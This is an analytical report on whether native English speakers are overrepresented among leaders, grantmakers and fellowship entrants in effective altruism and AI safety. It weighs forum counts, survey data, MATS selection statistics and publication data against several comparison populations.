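# Native English speakers and access to influential positions in effective altruism and AI safety organisations

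## What exactly is being claimed?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on what they find. According to the introductory essay *What is effective altruism?*, it began among scholars at Oxford University, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now take part. They pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming, prepare for pandemics and choose careers by the same kind of reasoning. Nobody joins formally, but the Centre for Effective Altruism acts somewhat like a head office. It runs the main conferences and the online forum, and had 66 core staff at the end of 2025. In *Building sustainable momentum*, the centre's progress report on that year, its chief executive describes its job as stewardship, which includes setting common goals for the movement and steering towards them.

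Much of the movement's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They set up the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal causes, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). It is also the largest single funder of "meta charities", groups that steer donors towards other charities, according to Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism says that relying too heavily on a single funder is one of the risks it wants to reduce.

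AI safety organisations research how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, train people for that work, or advise governments and companies on it. Many of them developed alongside effective altruism. People inspired by the movement helped found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and start alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. The field now has backers from outside the movement, but its funding is about as concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that itself makes grants, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million.

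### Why a few jobs matter so much

The thirteen funders in the bulletin are together expected to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, and they have about 140 full-time staff, including support roles. Some of the money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and Coefficient Giving's billion dollars also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Still, few people decide where the money goes. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, twelve part-time recommenders handled a 2026 round that ended with $63 million in recommended grants to 114 organisations.

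Several of these funders also seek out grantees instead of waiting for applications. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI safety grants through its own research. The Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. A researcher's chances therefore depend partly on whether a grantmaker has already met them, read their work or heard about them.

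Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, describes this dependence from the grantees' side. One program officer's decision, made under uncertainty, can largely determine whether a grantee survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars runs a donor advisory and a small fund, so would gain if donors spread their money more widely, a conflict of interest that Lewars acknowledges in the essay. Given the sums involved, there is little doubt that grantees depend on Coefficient Giving.

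A position of influence is a role that steers money, hiring, agendas or public argument. Grantmakers, directors of organisations, mentors on research programmes and people invited to meetings where leaders settle priorities all hold such positions. An ordinary research or operations job usually does not count. More of these positions may be created, because someone will have to decide where the donations from Anthropic's co-founders go. The AI company listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne. Lewars wants several large new funders, but concedes that they might add little variety of opinion if they all hired from the same pool of people.

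Nearly all work in effective altruism and AI safety happens in English, and some members of the movement think that people who grew up speaking it have an easier path to influential jobs.

### Who counts as a native speaker

A native English speaker is someone who mainly used English as a child. A non-native English speaker mainly used another language as a child, however good their English is now. *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy* (Peters, Cimendereli and colleagues, 2025) used similar wording in its survey of 1,615 philosophers, referring to the language or languages "you predominantly used as a child". The plural allows a person who grew up with two languages to be a native speaker of both. The paper cites an estimate that 7.3% of the world's population are native English speakers.

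Although the questionnaire began with a definition, some respondents classified themselves inconsistently. Peters and colleagues kept those who gave English as their native language but rated their own proficiency below native level, guessing that these respondents were indicating dyslexia or some other difficulty with the language. They excluded people who called themselves non-native in one answer and native in another.

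Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, compared definitions of "native speaker" across language research and found that scholars use the term for at least three things: a person's history (what they learned, when and where), their proficiency, and their identity. Someone who counts as a native speaker by one of these definitions often doesn't by another. One of their example profiles is Amy, who was born in Hong Kong, moved to Toronto at two, and spoke only Cantonese until preschool. At 23, she uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents. She calls Cantonese her mother tongue but doesn't consider herself fluent in it, and she doesn't fully identify as a native speaker of either language. If Amy were a program officer, two people counting native speakers might disagree about whether to include her.

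Race also affects whom people take for a native speaker, according to research on English teaching that Cheng and colleagues review. Someone who grew up speaking English in Lagos or Delhi is a native speaker by the definition above, but listeners in London or San Francisco may not hear their accent as standard, meaning normal for educated speakers in the listeners' own country. Any disadvantage that comes from accent could therefore affect that person, but not a Dane who learned English at school and sounds American.

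For reasons like these, Cheng and colleagues want researchers in their field to stop using the term "native speaker" and ask instead about the specific thing they care about, such as the order in which a person learned their languages. The editorial *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* (2022) adds that employers and teachers can use the label to exclude people. Peters and colleagues accept much of the criticism but keep the term because survey respondents recognise it. Childhood language is probably the least bad criterion for counting who holds influential jobs, because it is a fact about the past and does not build the conclusion into the definition, as "speaks excellent English" would.

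### Pham's argument

Alix Pham made the complaint in a forum post on 20 December 2023, titled *The privilege of native English speakers in reaching high-status, influential positions in EA*. Pham, who is French and trained in biomedical engineering, was then co-director of Effective Altruism Switzerland, and so was an insider with a leadership job, though in a national group and not at a funder. Pham later worked in biosecurity and AI governance, and now leads programmes at Effective Altruism France. Earlier in 2023, Pham had presented a rougher version on a conference panel in Boston to an audience of mostly native speakers, and admitted to being scared both times.

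The argument goes round in a circle, and it is easier to assess one step at a time.

Pham argues that the disadvantage starts in conversation, where people speaking a second language usually express their thoughts less exactly than they could in their first, and so seem less convincing or less clever. They also find it harder to follow native speakers, who talk fast and refer to films and television that others have not seen. Many don't ask native speakers to slow down or repeat themselves, because asking risks making them look incompetent.

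These small losses add up over a career. People who are harder to understand find it harder to stand out, get hired and have their views taken seriously, so the movement's leadership stays culturally narrow. Pham believed that people from native English-speaking cultures were overrepresented on the forum and in the grantmaking organisations and research institutions, and guessed that this was because English is easier for people who grew up with it and because the founders came from English-speaking countries.

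In the last step, leaders choose the next round of people and projects, and they tend to prefer whatever is familiar and clearly explained from their own point of view, which repeats the pattern. Pham emphasised grantmakers, with an example from Switzerland, because so few of them decide so much. A funder with no ill will could keep the pattern going for years by backing the proposals that honestly seem most promising.

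The post contains two separate ideas about language. One is about fluency: people express the same thought less well in a second language. Pham also suggests a cultural effect, in which different languages make different concepts available, so a leadership raised in English would be missing some thoughts altogether. Linguists have long argued about versions of this second idea, but the circle does not depend on it, since fluency alone would be enough to produce every step. The cultural idea matters mostly for judging what the movement loses.

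Pham presented all this as impressions, using phrases like "my guess" and "I'm afraid that". The closest thing to data is in a footnote, where Pham cited a 2020 survey of where members live, while acknowledging that residence is not the same as mother tongue. In the same footnote, Pham asked readers how many leading figures they could name who are non-native speakers, and estimated the share of native speakers on one organisation's staff. The post ends with questions, including how anyone could measure the impact that the movement is missing. Pham did not want funders to back projects they don't believe in, but hoped that a greater variety of grantmaking teams would widen what gets funded.

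Gogloza also raised the subject in *English as a dominant language in the movement*, drawing on research from other settings to warn that listeners tend to rate people with non-standard accents as less competent and less trustworthy, and that non-native speakers keep quiet in meetings for fear of seeming incompetent. It is unclear whether these findings apply to effective altruism.

### Three claims in one

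"Native speakers have a privilege in reaching influential positions" bundles together at least three claims:

1. Native English speakers are overrepresented in positions of influence.
2. Language is a cause of that.
3. The result is unfair, or wasteful, or both.

A person can accept any of these and reject the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether native English speakers are overrepresented among leaders depends on the comparison population, the group against which their share is judged. Take an invented organisation where 14 of the 20 senior staff, or 70%, are native speakers. That is nearly ten times their 7.3% share of the world population, but almost any employer in Manchester would show a similar ratio. If half of the movement's members are native speakers, the share among senior staff is 1.4 times as high. If 70% of applicants were native speakers, there is no overrepresentation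 at the hiring stage. Chance also matters with numbers this small. If 20 people were drawn at random from a membership that was half native speakers, 14 or more of them would be native speakers about 6% of the time.

A better comparison could build on figures the movement already has. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CEA is growing again* that 58,000 people explored effective altruism through the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025, that 10,000 were actively involved, and that 4,900 had begun to take substantial steps because of it. About 2,700 recent participants held jobs that the centre classes as high-impact. These figures measure engagement, not language. Recording mother tongue at each tier, and then among directors and grantmakers, would show whether non-native speakers drop out, and where.

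Counting native speakers in influential positions cannot establish the causal claim, because native speakers also tend to live in particular countries, attend particular universities and have heard of effective altruism earlier, and any of these might explain the difference. The cleanest evidence would come from experiments in which assessors judge the same answer in different accents, or the same proposal before and after a language edit. Failing that, an organisation could follow its applicants through a hiring round and compare native and non-native speakers with similar records from similar places. Peters and colleagues made a similar comparison in a survey of philosophers, adjusting for academic position and region of residence, although such surveys rely on what people report about themselves.

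Language could also affect who gets hired even if non-native speakers hold a proportionate share of leadership positions. Suppose the non-native speakers who apply are better qualified on average, because the less determined ones gave up earlier. They might then win a proportionate share of the jobs while still losing some to weaker candidates whose English is more fluent.

The last claim contains two separate charges, that the pattern is "unfair" and that it is "wasteful". Whether it is unfair depends partly on values and partly on what the jobs require. If a director must spend the day persuading donors in English, it is reasonable to select for fluency, even though nobody chooses their first language. Whether the pattern is wasteful is a factual question about whether these organisations would make better decisions, or find better people, if they put less weight on polished English. Pham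 thought they would, arguing that a narrow leadership misses perspectives. Testing this would require knowing how well fluency at interview predicts job performance, and how the projects that funders turned down would have done. Hardly anyone collects the second kind of information, for any group of applicants.

Critics of the complaint dispute different parts of it. Sarah Levin, commenting on the post, found the pattern believable but denied that it is a problem, arguing that communicating in English is one of the most important skills for most of these jobs. Others attribute the pattern to country and university, since the organisations began in Britain and the United States and recruit from top universities there. A newer reply is that AI writing and translation tools are removing whatever advantage native speakers had.

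## Are native English speakers overrepresented among effective altruism's leaders and funders?

Native English speakers are probably overrepresented among effective altruism's leaders and funders compared with the movement as a whole, but the evidence is thin. It consists of hand counts from December 2023 that cover about fifty leaders and grantmakers, and misjudging the native language of one or two of them would noticeably weaken the case. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking these people which language they grew up with.

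### The counts under Pham's post

Jonathan Michel posted the main counts as a comment on Pham's article. Like Pham, Michel was part of the movement. He had helped run the effective altruism group in Bayreuth, Germany, for about four years and then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Michel started with the Meta Coordination Forum of September 2023, an invitation-only meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area. "Meta" here means work on building up the movement rather than on a cause such as malaria. The meeting began in 2016 as the Leader's Forum and brings together a few dozen core members each year, according to *Meta Coordination Forum*, an entry in the online forum's topic guide. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the organisers wrote that 43 people planned to attend and named the 31 who were willing to be listed publicly.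 Michel looked at the LinkedIn profiles of those 31 and judged that 22 were native English speakers and 7 were not, but could not tell for the other 2. Excluding those 2, 76% of the 29 were native speakers.

Pham had been especially worried about funding for community building, which includes grants to local groups and the people who run them. Michel therefore also counted the staff of three teams that fund this work.

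| Team in December 2023 | Native English speakers | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), capacity building | 4 | 6 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Groups Team | 3 | 6 |
| EA Funds, grant managers | 4 | 4 |
| EA Funds, grant advisors | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 23 |

So 70% of the funders' staff were native speakers, a slightly lower share than at the meeting.

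Pham replied that only 4 of the roughly 40 people who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism were non-native speakers, and that 3 of those 4 were on the Groups Team. The centre's staff was therefore about 90% native, a higher share than at the meeting or across the three funding teams combined. However, this figure is the weakest evidence about influence, because a staff of 40 includes many people in ordinary operations or events jobs. The Groups Team, which Michel classed as a funder, was half non-native. Perhaps a team that works with groups all over the world has more reason to hire people from different countries.

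### How reliable are they?

A LinkedIn profile shows where someone studied and worked, and sometimes which languages they speak, but it has no entry for childhood language. The highest proficiency level is "native or bilingual proficiency", which a person who learned English at school might select in good faith. Michel called the measure "very crude" and did not explain which clues decided each case. Michel also worked alone, so there was no second set of judgements to compare.

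Mistakes could go in either direction. A German who did an undergraduate degree in Boston and stayed there may look like a native speaker on LinkedIn, while a Singaporean who spoke English at home may not. People like Amy, the Toronto resident who spoke only Cantonese until preschool, would be hard to classify even with a full biography.

The 76% describes only the people who agreed to be named, and 12 of the 43 planned attendees kept their names off the list. The native share of all 43 would be 51% if those 12 and the 2 doubtful cases were all non-native speakers, and 84% if they were all native speakers. Neither extreme is likely, since there is no obvious reason why wanting privacy would be linked to a person's mother tongue.

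It is also debatable how well the meeting represents the movement's leaders. The organisers warned that the attendees were not a canonical list of leaders and did not make decisions as a group. They invited some people because they ran organisations or teams, and others for their expertise. But they expected the discussions to affect what important decision-makers did next, and admitted that the event might entrench the attendees' roles. Attendees can therefore be counted as influential, but only within movement-building. For example, a programme officer who grants tens of millions of dollars for malaria prevention might never attend such a meeting.

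Some readers of the announcement thought the list of attendees leaned towards the English-speaking world. One commenter could think of only two named attendees who had built groups outside it, even though about 40% of respondents to the movement's 2022 survey lived in countries where English is not the main language. This complaint was about experience rather than mother tongue, so an American who had spent five years running a group in Prague would have counted. Replying to a similar comment, one of the organisers accepted that they might have invited too few people who run local and national groups.

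### What the movement's own survey can tell

The obvious comparison is between the leaders and the movement's members. The best source on the members is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. More than 2,000 people answered it in 2024. They chose to take part, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the whole movement, though the survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond.

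The survey has apparently never included a question about first language. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, which documents the analysis of the 2020 survey, lists the key variables as age, gender, student status, race, living in the United States, income and working in academia. The published results for 2024 cover many more subjects, including diet, but not language. When a commenter under Pham's post suggested adding questions about whether language holds people back, Pham was unsure that they would detect the problem, because people cannot report poor impressions that others have formed of them but kept to themselves. That is a fair concern about measuring bias, but it does not apply to a question about childhood language, which would be enough to settle whether native speakers are overrepresented.

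Without that question, the closest available data is on where members live. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* reported that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 4.8% in Canada and 3.9% in Australia, a total of 56.6%. Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%) each had more respondents than either Canada or Australia.

Neither Michel nor the survey team compared the two sets of figures, so this comparison is new, and it is rough. It assumes that everyone in those four countries is a native English speaker and nobody elsewhere is. On that assumption, native speakers make up 56.6% of members and 76% of the people counted at the meeting, 1.3 times their share of the membership. If attendance had matched the membership, 16 or 17 of the 29 attendees would have been native speakers, but Michel found 22.

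A random draw of 29 people from a population that was 56.6% native English speakers would include 22 or more native speakers about 2.6% of the time. That looks like fairly good evidence of a real difference, but small changes to the count or the baseline could weaken it. If Michel mistook one non-native speaker for a native one, the count falls to 21 and the probability of getting at least that many rises to 6%. With two such mistakes, it is 12%. Adding the two people Michel was unsure about makes it 7% if both were non-native speakers and 1.3% if both were native. The 2022 survey is closer in time to the meeting, and the commenter's figure implies that 60% of members then lived in English-speaking countries. With that share as the baseline, the probability of 22 or more native speakers among 29 people is nearly 6%.

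The organisers did not draw names at random either. They consulted two senior people in the movement, Claire Zabel and James Snowden, and took suggestions from the first people they invited. People tend to suggest people they know, so one invitation makes certain others more likely, and a group chosen this way can easily end up far from the average in nationality, age, university or anything else that friends and colleagues share. The 2.6% is therefore useful mainly for ruling out chance in a small sample, and cannot be used to determine whether the organisers or their advisers favoured fluent speakers.

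### Living in Britain is not the same as growing up with English

Country of residence is a poor guide to native language because many members have moved from one country to another. In the 2024 survey, Elsey and Moss found that 12.4% of respondents living in the United States came from another country, compared with 34.1% in the United Kingdom and about a third in Canada. Switzerland had the highest share at 62%, most of them from Germany and the next largest group from France.

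These figures allow an estimate of how far off the 56.6% might be. If every respondent who moved to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada were a non-native speaker, the native share would fall to about 46%, with Australia left unadjusted because no figure is available. That is too low, since some of those who moved are native speakers, such as Americans in London and Britons in New York. Counting native speakers who live in places such as Berlin, Dublin, Auckland or Singapore would raise the share, while excluding people born in the United States who spoke a language such as Spanish or Polish at home would lower it.

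Half is a guess, though a reasonable one. If half of the members are native speakers, a random draw of 29 would include 22 or more of them only 0.4% of the time, so the meeting looks more unusual than it did with the 56.6% figure. Accounting for migration therefore strengthens the case for overrepresentation, though possible mistakes in reading LinkedIn profiles mostly make it less certain.

In the forum discussion *A few more relevant categories to think about diversity in*, a Swedish commenter wanted to count Sweden as an English-speaking country because they were fluent enough for English not to be a hindrance. That makes sense for judging who can follow a conference talk, but not for judging whether people raised speaking English have an advantage over everyone else, because it would group some of the people who might be at a disadvantage with native speakers.

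### Compared with whom?

All of this takes the membership as the comparison population. Other choices give very different answers.

Native English speakers are overrepresented relative to the world's population. Their share at the meeting was more than ten times the 7.3% that Peters and colleagues cite for the world. This matters if the concern is that a movement hoping to help everyone hears mostly from a small part of humanity. But the comparison is almost useless as evidence about promotion within the movement, because most people have never heard of effective altruism and many don't speak English.

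A narrower comparison group is everyone who uses English. One commenter under Pham's post estimated that about 400 million people speak English natively and about 1.5 billion speak it as a second language, which would make 21% of all users native. The 7.3% estimate implies close to 600 million native speakers, which would raise the share to about 28%. The commenter was thinking of readers whom the movement could reach but doesn't, and the comparison suits that purpose. It suits hiring less well, because the second-language total includes people who read English comfortably but could not run a meeting in it.

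If most people at the meeting lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, which is plausible given where the main organisations started, they can be compared with only the members who live in those two countries. About 81% of those members come from the country they live in, based on the survey's figures on residence and origin. If all of that 81% are native English speakers and none of the rest are, the meeting's 76% share of native speakers is slightly lower than expected.

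| Comparison population | Native share | Meeting (76% native) | Funders' staff (70% native) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 7% | 10 times as high | 10 times as high |
| All users of English | 21% to 28% | 2.7 to 3.6 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| Survey respondents, going by residence | 57% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Respondents living in the US or UK, going by origin | 81% | 0.9 times | 0.9 times |

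The same count of leaders can therefore show a gross imbalance, a modest one or none. The third row suits Pham's argument best, because the claim was that people who have already joined the movement rise more easily if English is their first language. But if the language of the books, talks and online discussions puts people off before they join, comparing leaders with members will miss that loss.

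The last row limits what the counts can prove, but it does not refute Pham. It suggests that the imbalance may be between members in the two big English-speaking countries and members elsewhere, with little difference between native and non-native speakers who live in the same place. Whether people need good English to move to those countries is a separate question, as is whether members there joined earlier and are more involved.

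People outside the organisations cannot tell whether a hiring round favoured native speakers. They would need to know how many native speakers applied, and none of the funders that Michel counted appears to publish that number.

### The gap among grantmakers is weaker

Pham suspected that the problem was worst in the funding of community building, but Michel's count only weakly supports that. Based on where members live, 13 of the 23 people on the three funding teams would be expected to be native speakers, and 16 were. A random draw would produce 16 or more about 15% of the time, or about 5% of the time if half the members were native speakers. The count therefore fits a moderate advantage for native speakers, but it fits no advantage nearly as well.

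The share of native speakers also varied a lot between teams, although each team was so small that one new colleague would have changed its percentage considerably. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, had 9 native speakers among 11 people. The funders look more mixed than the meeting only because of the six people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's Groups Team. At the other two funders, 13 of 17 people (76%) were native speakers, the same share as at the meeting.

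The two counts can't be treated as a single sample of 52, because they overlap and come from the same professional circle. The head of the Groups Team, for example, was also on the meeting's public list. The funding count is also limited to community building. It includes nobody who makes grants for global health or animal welfare, and only the six people on one team at Open Philanthropy.

### No newer count seems to exist

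The people in these positions have changed a good deal since 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) names 31 of the about 40 people expected to attend, and only 14 of them were on the previous year's public list. In 2023 the organisers wanted a rough cross-section of movement-building work, while in 2024 they looked mainly for people who could make progress on the movement's reputation and funding, including a few specialists who led no organisation. Nobody appears to have published a count of native languages for the 2024 meeting, and surnames would be a poor guide, because many people called Schmidt or Patel grew up speaking English.

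The page *Meta Coordination Forum* links to several memos by participants in the 2025 meeting, on subjects such as charitable giving and sharing good job candidates, but not to a list of attendees. There is no count for 2026 either.

The funders are no easier to check from outside. Built In's *Coefficient Giving*, a company profile on a jobs website, lists 201 employees, so the six people Michel looked at on the capacity-building team would be about 3% of today's staff even if all of them still worked there. EA Funds seems to have published nothing on the subject. The short biographies on the Centre for Effective Altruism's public staff page typically give jobs and degrees, which don't show whether someone is a native English speaker. For example, one mentions work in Cambridge and London and a mathematics degree from Warwick.

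Better figures would be easy to collect. Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results* already includes a heading for English as a first language, alongside age, disability and residency status. If the EA Survey asked members the same question, and the large funders asked their own staff, the samples would soon be large enough to test for overrepresentation. If 57% of members were native speakers, a 76% share among 100 leaders and grantmakers would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and misclassifying a few people would make little difference.

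## Is the pattern the same in AI safety organisations?

The pattern may be the same, but nobody appears to have made even a rough count of the native languages of AI safety's leaders, as Michel did for effective altruism. The available evidence covers applicants to one large fellowship, researchers who answered a survey, and authors of papers, rather than leaders. It gives good reason to think that non-native speakers do a large share of the world's AI research, but we can still only guess whether they also hold a large share of the influential jobs in AI safety.

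### Routes to influence

The AI safety field is small. One estimate from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The estimate was based on the websites of 115 organisations and, for groups with wider interests, on guesses about what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. Readers disputed some of the guesses. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Others pointed to missing organisations and to university researchers who work on safety without calling it that.

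Influential people in AI safety include heads of research groups, directors of policy institutes, managers of safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the grantmakers who fund much of the work. Mentors are also influential, since many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months in which an established researcher supervises their project. Of 647 participants and alumni of nine such fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other. Fellows tended to stay within either technical or governance programmes. Thirteen people had moved between the technical programmes MATS and SPAR, and another thirteen between the governance programmes GovAI and ERA.

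MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the best documented of these programmes. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team, including Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. MATS says it added a track in the second half of 2026 for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, so some future fellows will be aiming directly for influential positions.

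In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni with 123 respondents, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had given them a mentor's reference. The respondents were probably more successful than average, but their answers make it plausible that getting into MATS helps a career beyond what fellows learn there. If language affects who gets in, it could therefore have a lasting effect on careers.

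### What "international" leaves out

MATS says that all nationalities can apply and that roughly half of its fellows are international. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for the leaders' meeting, where about a quarter of the people Michel could classify were non-native speakers, because international fellows may be native English speakers. Fellows are also at the start of the route to influential positions, while the people at that meeting were well along it.

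MATS's recruitment posts don't define "international". The eligibility rules in MATS's *Summer 2025* distinguish US from non-US citizens, so the word may mean people without American citizenship. That would include native English speakers from countries such as Scotland, New Zealand and Canada, and exclude American citizens whose first language isn't English.

In a hypothetical cohort of 120 fellows, 60 are US citizens and 60 are not. If 20 of the non-citizens grew up speaking English and 10 of the citizens mainly spoke another language as children, 50 fellows, or 42%, are non-native speakers. Equally reasonable guesses would give 30% or 50%. Without asking fellows about their childhood language, a programme can't tell where in that range the real figure falls.

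### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (2026) published 31 analyses of its selection process, covering five cohorts of applicants. Together they show in unusual detail how an AI safety programme selects people.

In the summer 2026 cohort (10.0), 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model first removed about 10% of applicants for clearly falling below a minimum standard. A language model then scored the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. After the scoring, 804 people remained and applied to individual mentors or small groups of mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and the other three-quarters or so went no further.

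Spoken English probably matters most at this last stage, where applicants may face interviews, work tests and reference checks, depending on the mentor. The written stages also depend on English, but a language model does much of the reading, and MATS doesn't report whether it scores the same ideas lower when the phrasing is unidiomatic.

Cohort 10.0 was also the first with a centralised application review. Previously each mentor's stream had reviewed its own applicants. The new review was "partially-blinded", meaning that MATS hid some information about applicants from reviewers, though it does not specify which.

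MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compared the results with those of the three previous cohorts. The outcome was whether an applicant met the mentors' standard.

| Cohort | Men who met the standard | Women who met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlap in every cohort. MATS concluded that the change in process had no dramatic visible effect on outcomes by gender. The figures for cohort 10.0 cover only 1,373 applicants, because the rest had no usable entry for gender or race. The results for race are even less informative, because most groups were small and many applicants in cohort 9.0 had no race recorded.

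The comparison does not include country or first language. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks the number of applicants, their education and whether they were students, but it does not include country or first language either. MATS must know something about where its fellows come from, though, because it reports that half are international.

Asking applicants on the form whether they are native English speakers would make the test possible. If half of the 2,203 applicants were non-native speakers, and mentors ranked 10.3% of the native speakers but only 6.9% of the others, a comparison would detect the gap about four times in five. Detecting a smaller gap might take two or three cohorts. The result would not show that language caused the difference, but it would be far better than the current evidence.

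Blinding did not necessarily remove a disadvantage from language, because anyone reading an applicant's essay still sees the applicant's English, even if the organisation hides their name, photograph and university.

### The one mention of non-native speakers

In a separate analysis, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and found that 37% of the applicants it could check had at least one answer flagged as AI-generated. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* warns that the tool can wrongly flag people, especially non-native speakers who used ChatGPT or Grammarly only to edit their own writing.

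The most widely answered question asked for the applicant's reasoning about how research reduces risk. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the people whose answers to it were flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers were marking down text that sounded like AI or whether the flagged answers were worse. The relationship was weaker among people who reached the mentors. Some non-native speakers may therefore have lost places for correcting their English, but nobody knows whether any did, or how many.

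Another finding bears on language indirectly. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were ranked 19.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for everyone else. Only 250 applicants had such a referee. They may have had more relevant experience, but the figures also fit Pham's worry that those who already know the right people get ahead.

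MATS also found, in three cohorts, that scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Mentors rated only the people who got in, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That seems sensible on the evidence, but a coding test depends less on good English than an essay or an interview does, so dropping it might make fluency count for more.

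### Most of the research happens elsewhere

The organisations on the field-size list do only a small part of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, counted English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 and credited each one to every country where an author's organisation was based.

| Country | Share of all AI safety articles | Share of highly cited ones |
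|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% |
| China | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% |
| India | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 2% | 4% |

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together account for about 30% of the articles and 44% of the highly cited ones. Researchers in different countries often write together, and each country gets credit for the article, so both totals count some articles twice. But the 30% could also be too low, because some articles lack information about where their authors work. The four countries have slightly more than half of the credits among the ten countries with the most articles. The data covers only publications in English, so it overstates the importance of English-speaking countries.

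An author's location is a poor guide to their first language, for the same reasons that a member's country of residence is. For example, a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts towards the American total. The share of native speakers among the authors is therefore probably well below the share of articles from English-speaking countries.

Few of these authors seem to belong to the network of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A research team recently used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 about AI safety. It then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. About 600 papers had a link, and roughly three-quarters had no known link. The share without one is growing. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the team could check for 2026 had a link. The search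 missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the overall finding.

The difference is easy to see in China. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote 588 of the articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, second only to Carnegie Mellon University, and Tsinghua had the most highly cited articles. But the list of 70 technical organisations behind the estimate of the field's size includes no group at Tsinghua, and its only entry from a Chinese university is a team of about ten at Peking University. A reader of the estimate recommended looking through Chinese research institutes for missing entries.

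The answer depends partly on what counts as an AI safety organisation. If the term covers the groups that Western funders and fellowships know about, its leaders may well be mostly native English speakers. If it covers everyone who leads a team working on the safety of AI systems, native speakers are probably a minority, because many of those teams are in China, Germany, India and other countries where most people grow up speaking another language. The difference may also reflect differing interests rather than unfair exclusion, since the publication count defines AI safety broadly and many of the researchers it includes may have little interest in the catastrophic risks that concern the smaller network.

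### Where leading AI researchers come from

Technical safety teams recruit from the wider field of AI research, so AI researchers are another useful comparison group. The best recent data comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). They traced more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, and found that 57% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Even if everyone who took their first degree outside China were a native English speaker, most of these researchers would not be.

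An earlier article by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the place of a first degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin. It is probably a fairly good proxy for language here, because few people from English-speaking countries take a first degree in China. It is more likely to miss Chinese speakers, since many Chinese students go abroad at eighteen. The Economist separately estimated that half of the researchers at the same conference started their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

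Many of these people work in China and would not apply for a job in Berkeley, so a fairer comparison includes only researchers who already work in the United States. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang found that the share of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees had risen by four percentage points by 2025, which would make it about 42%. Including graduates from India, Iran, France and elsewhere would raise the non-native share further, quite possibly above half.

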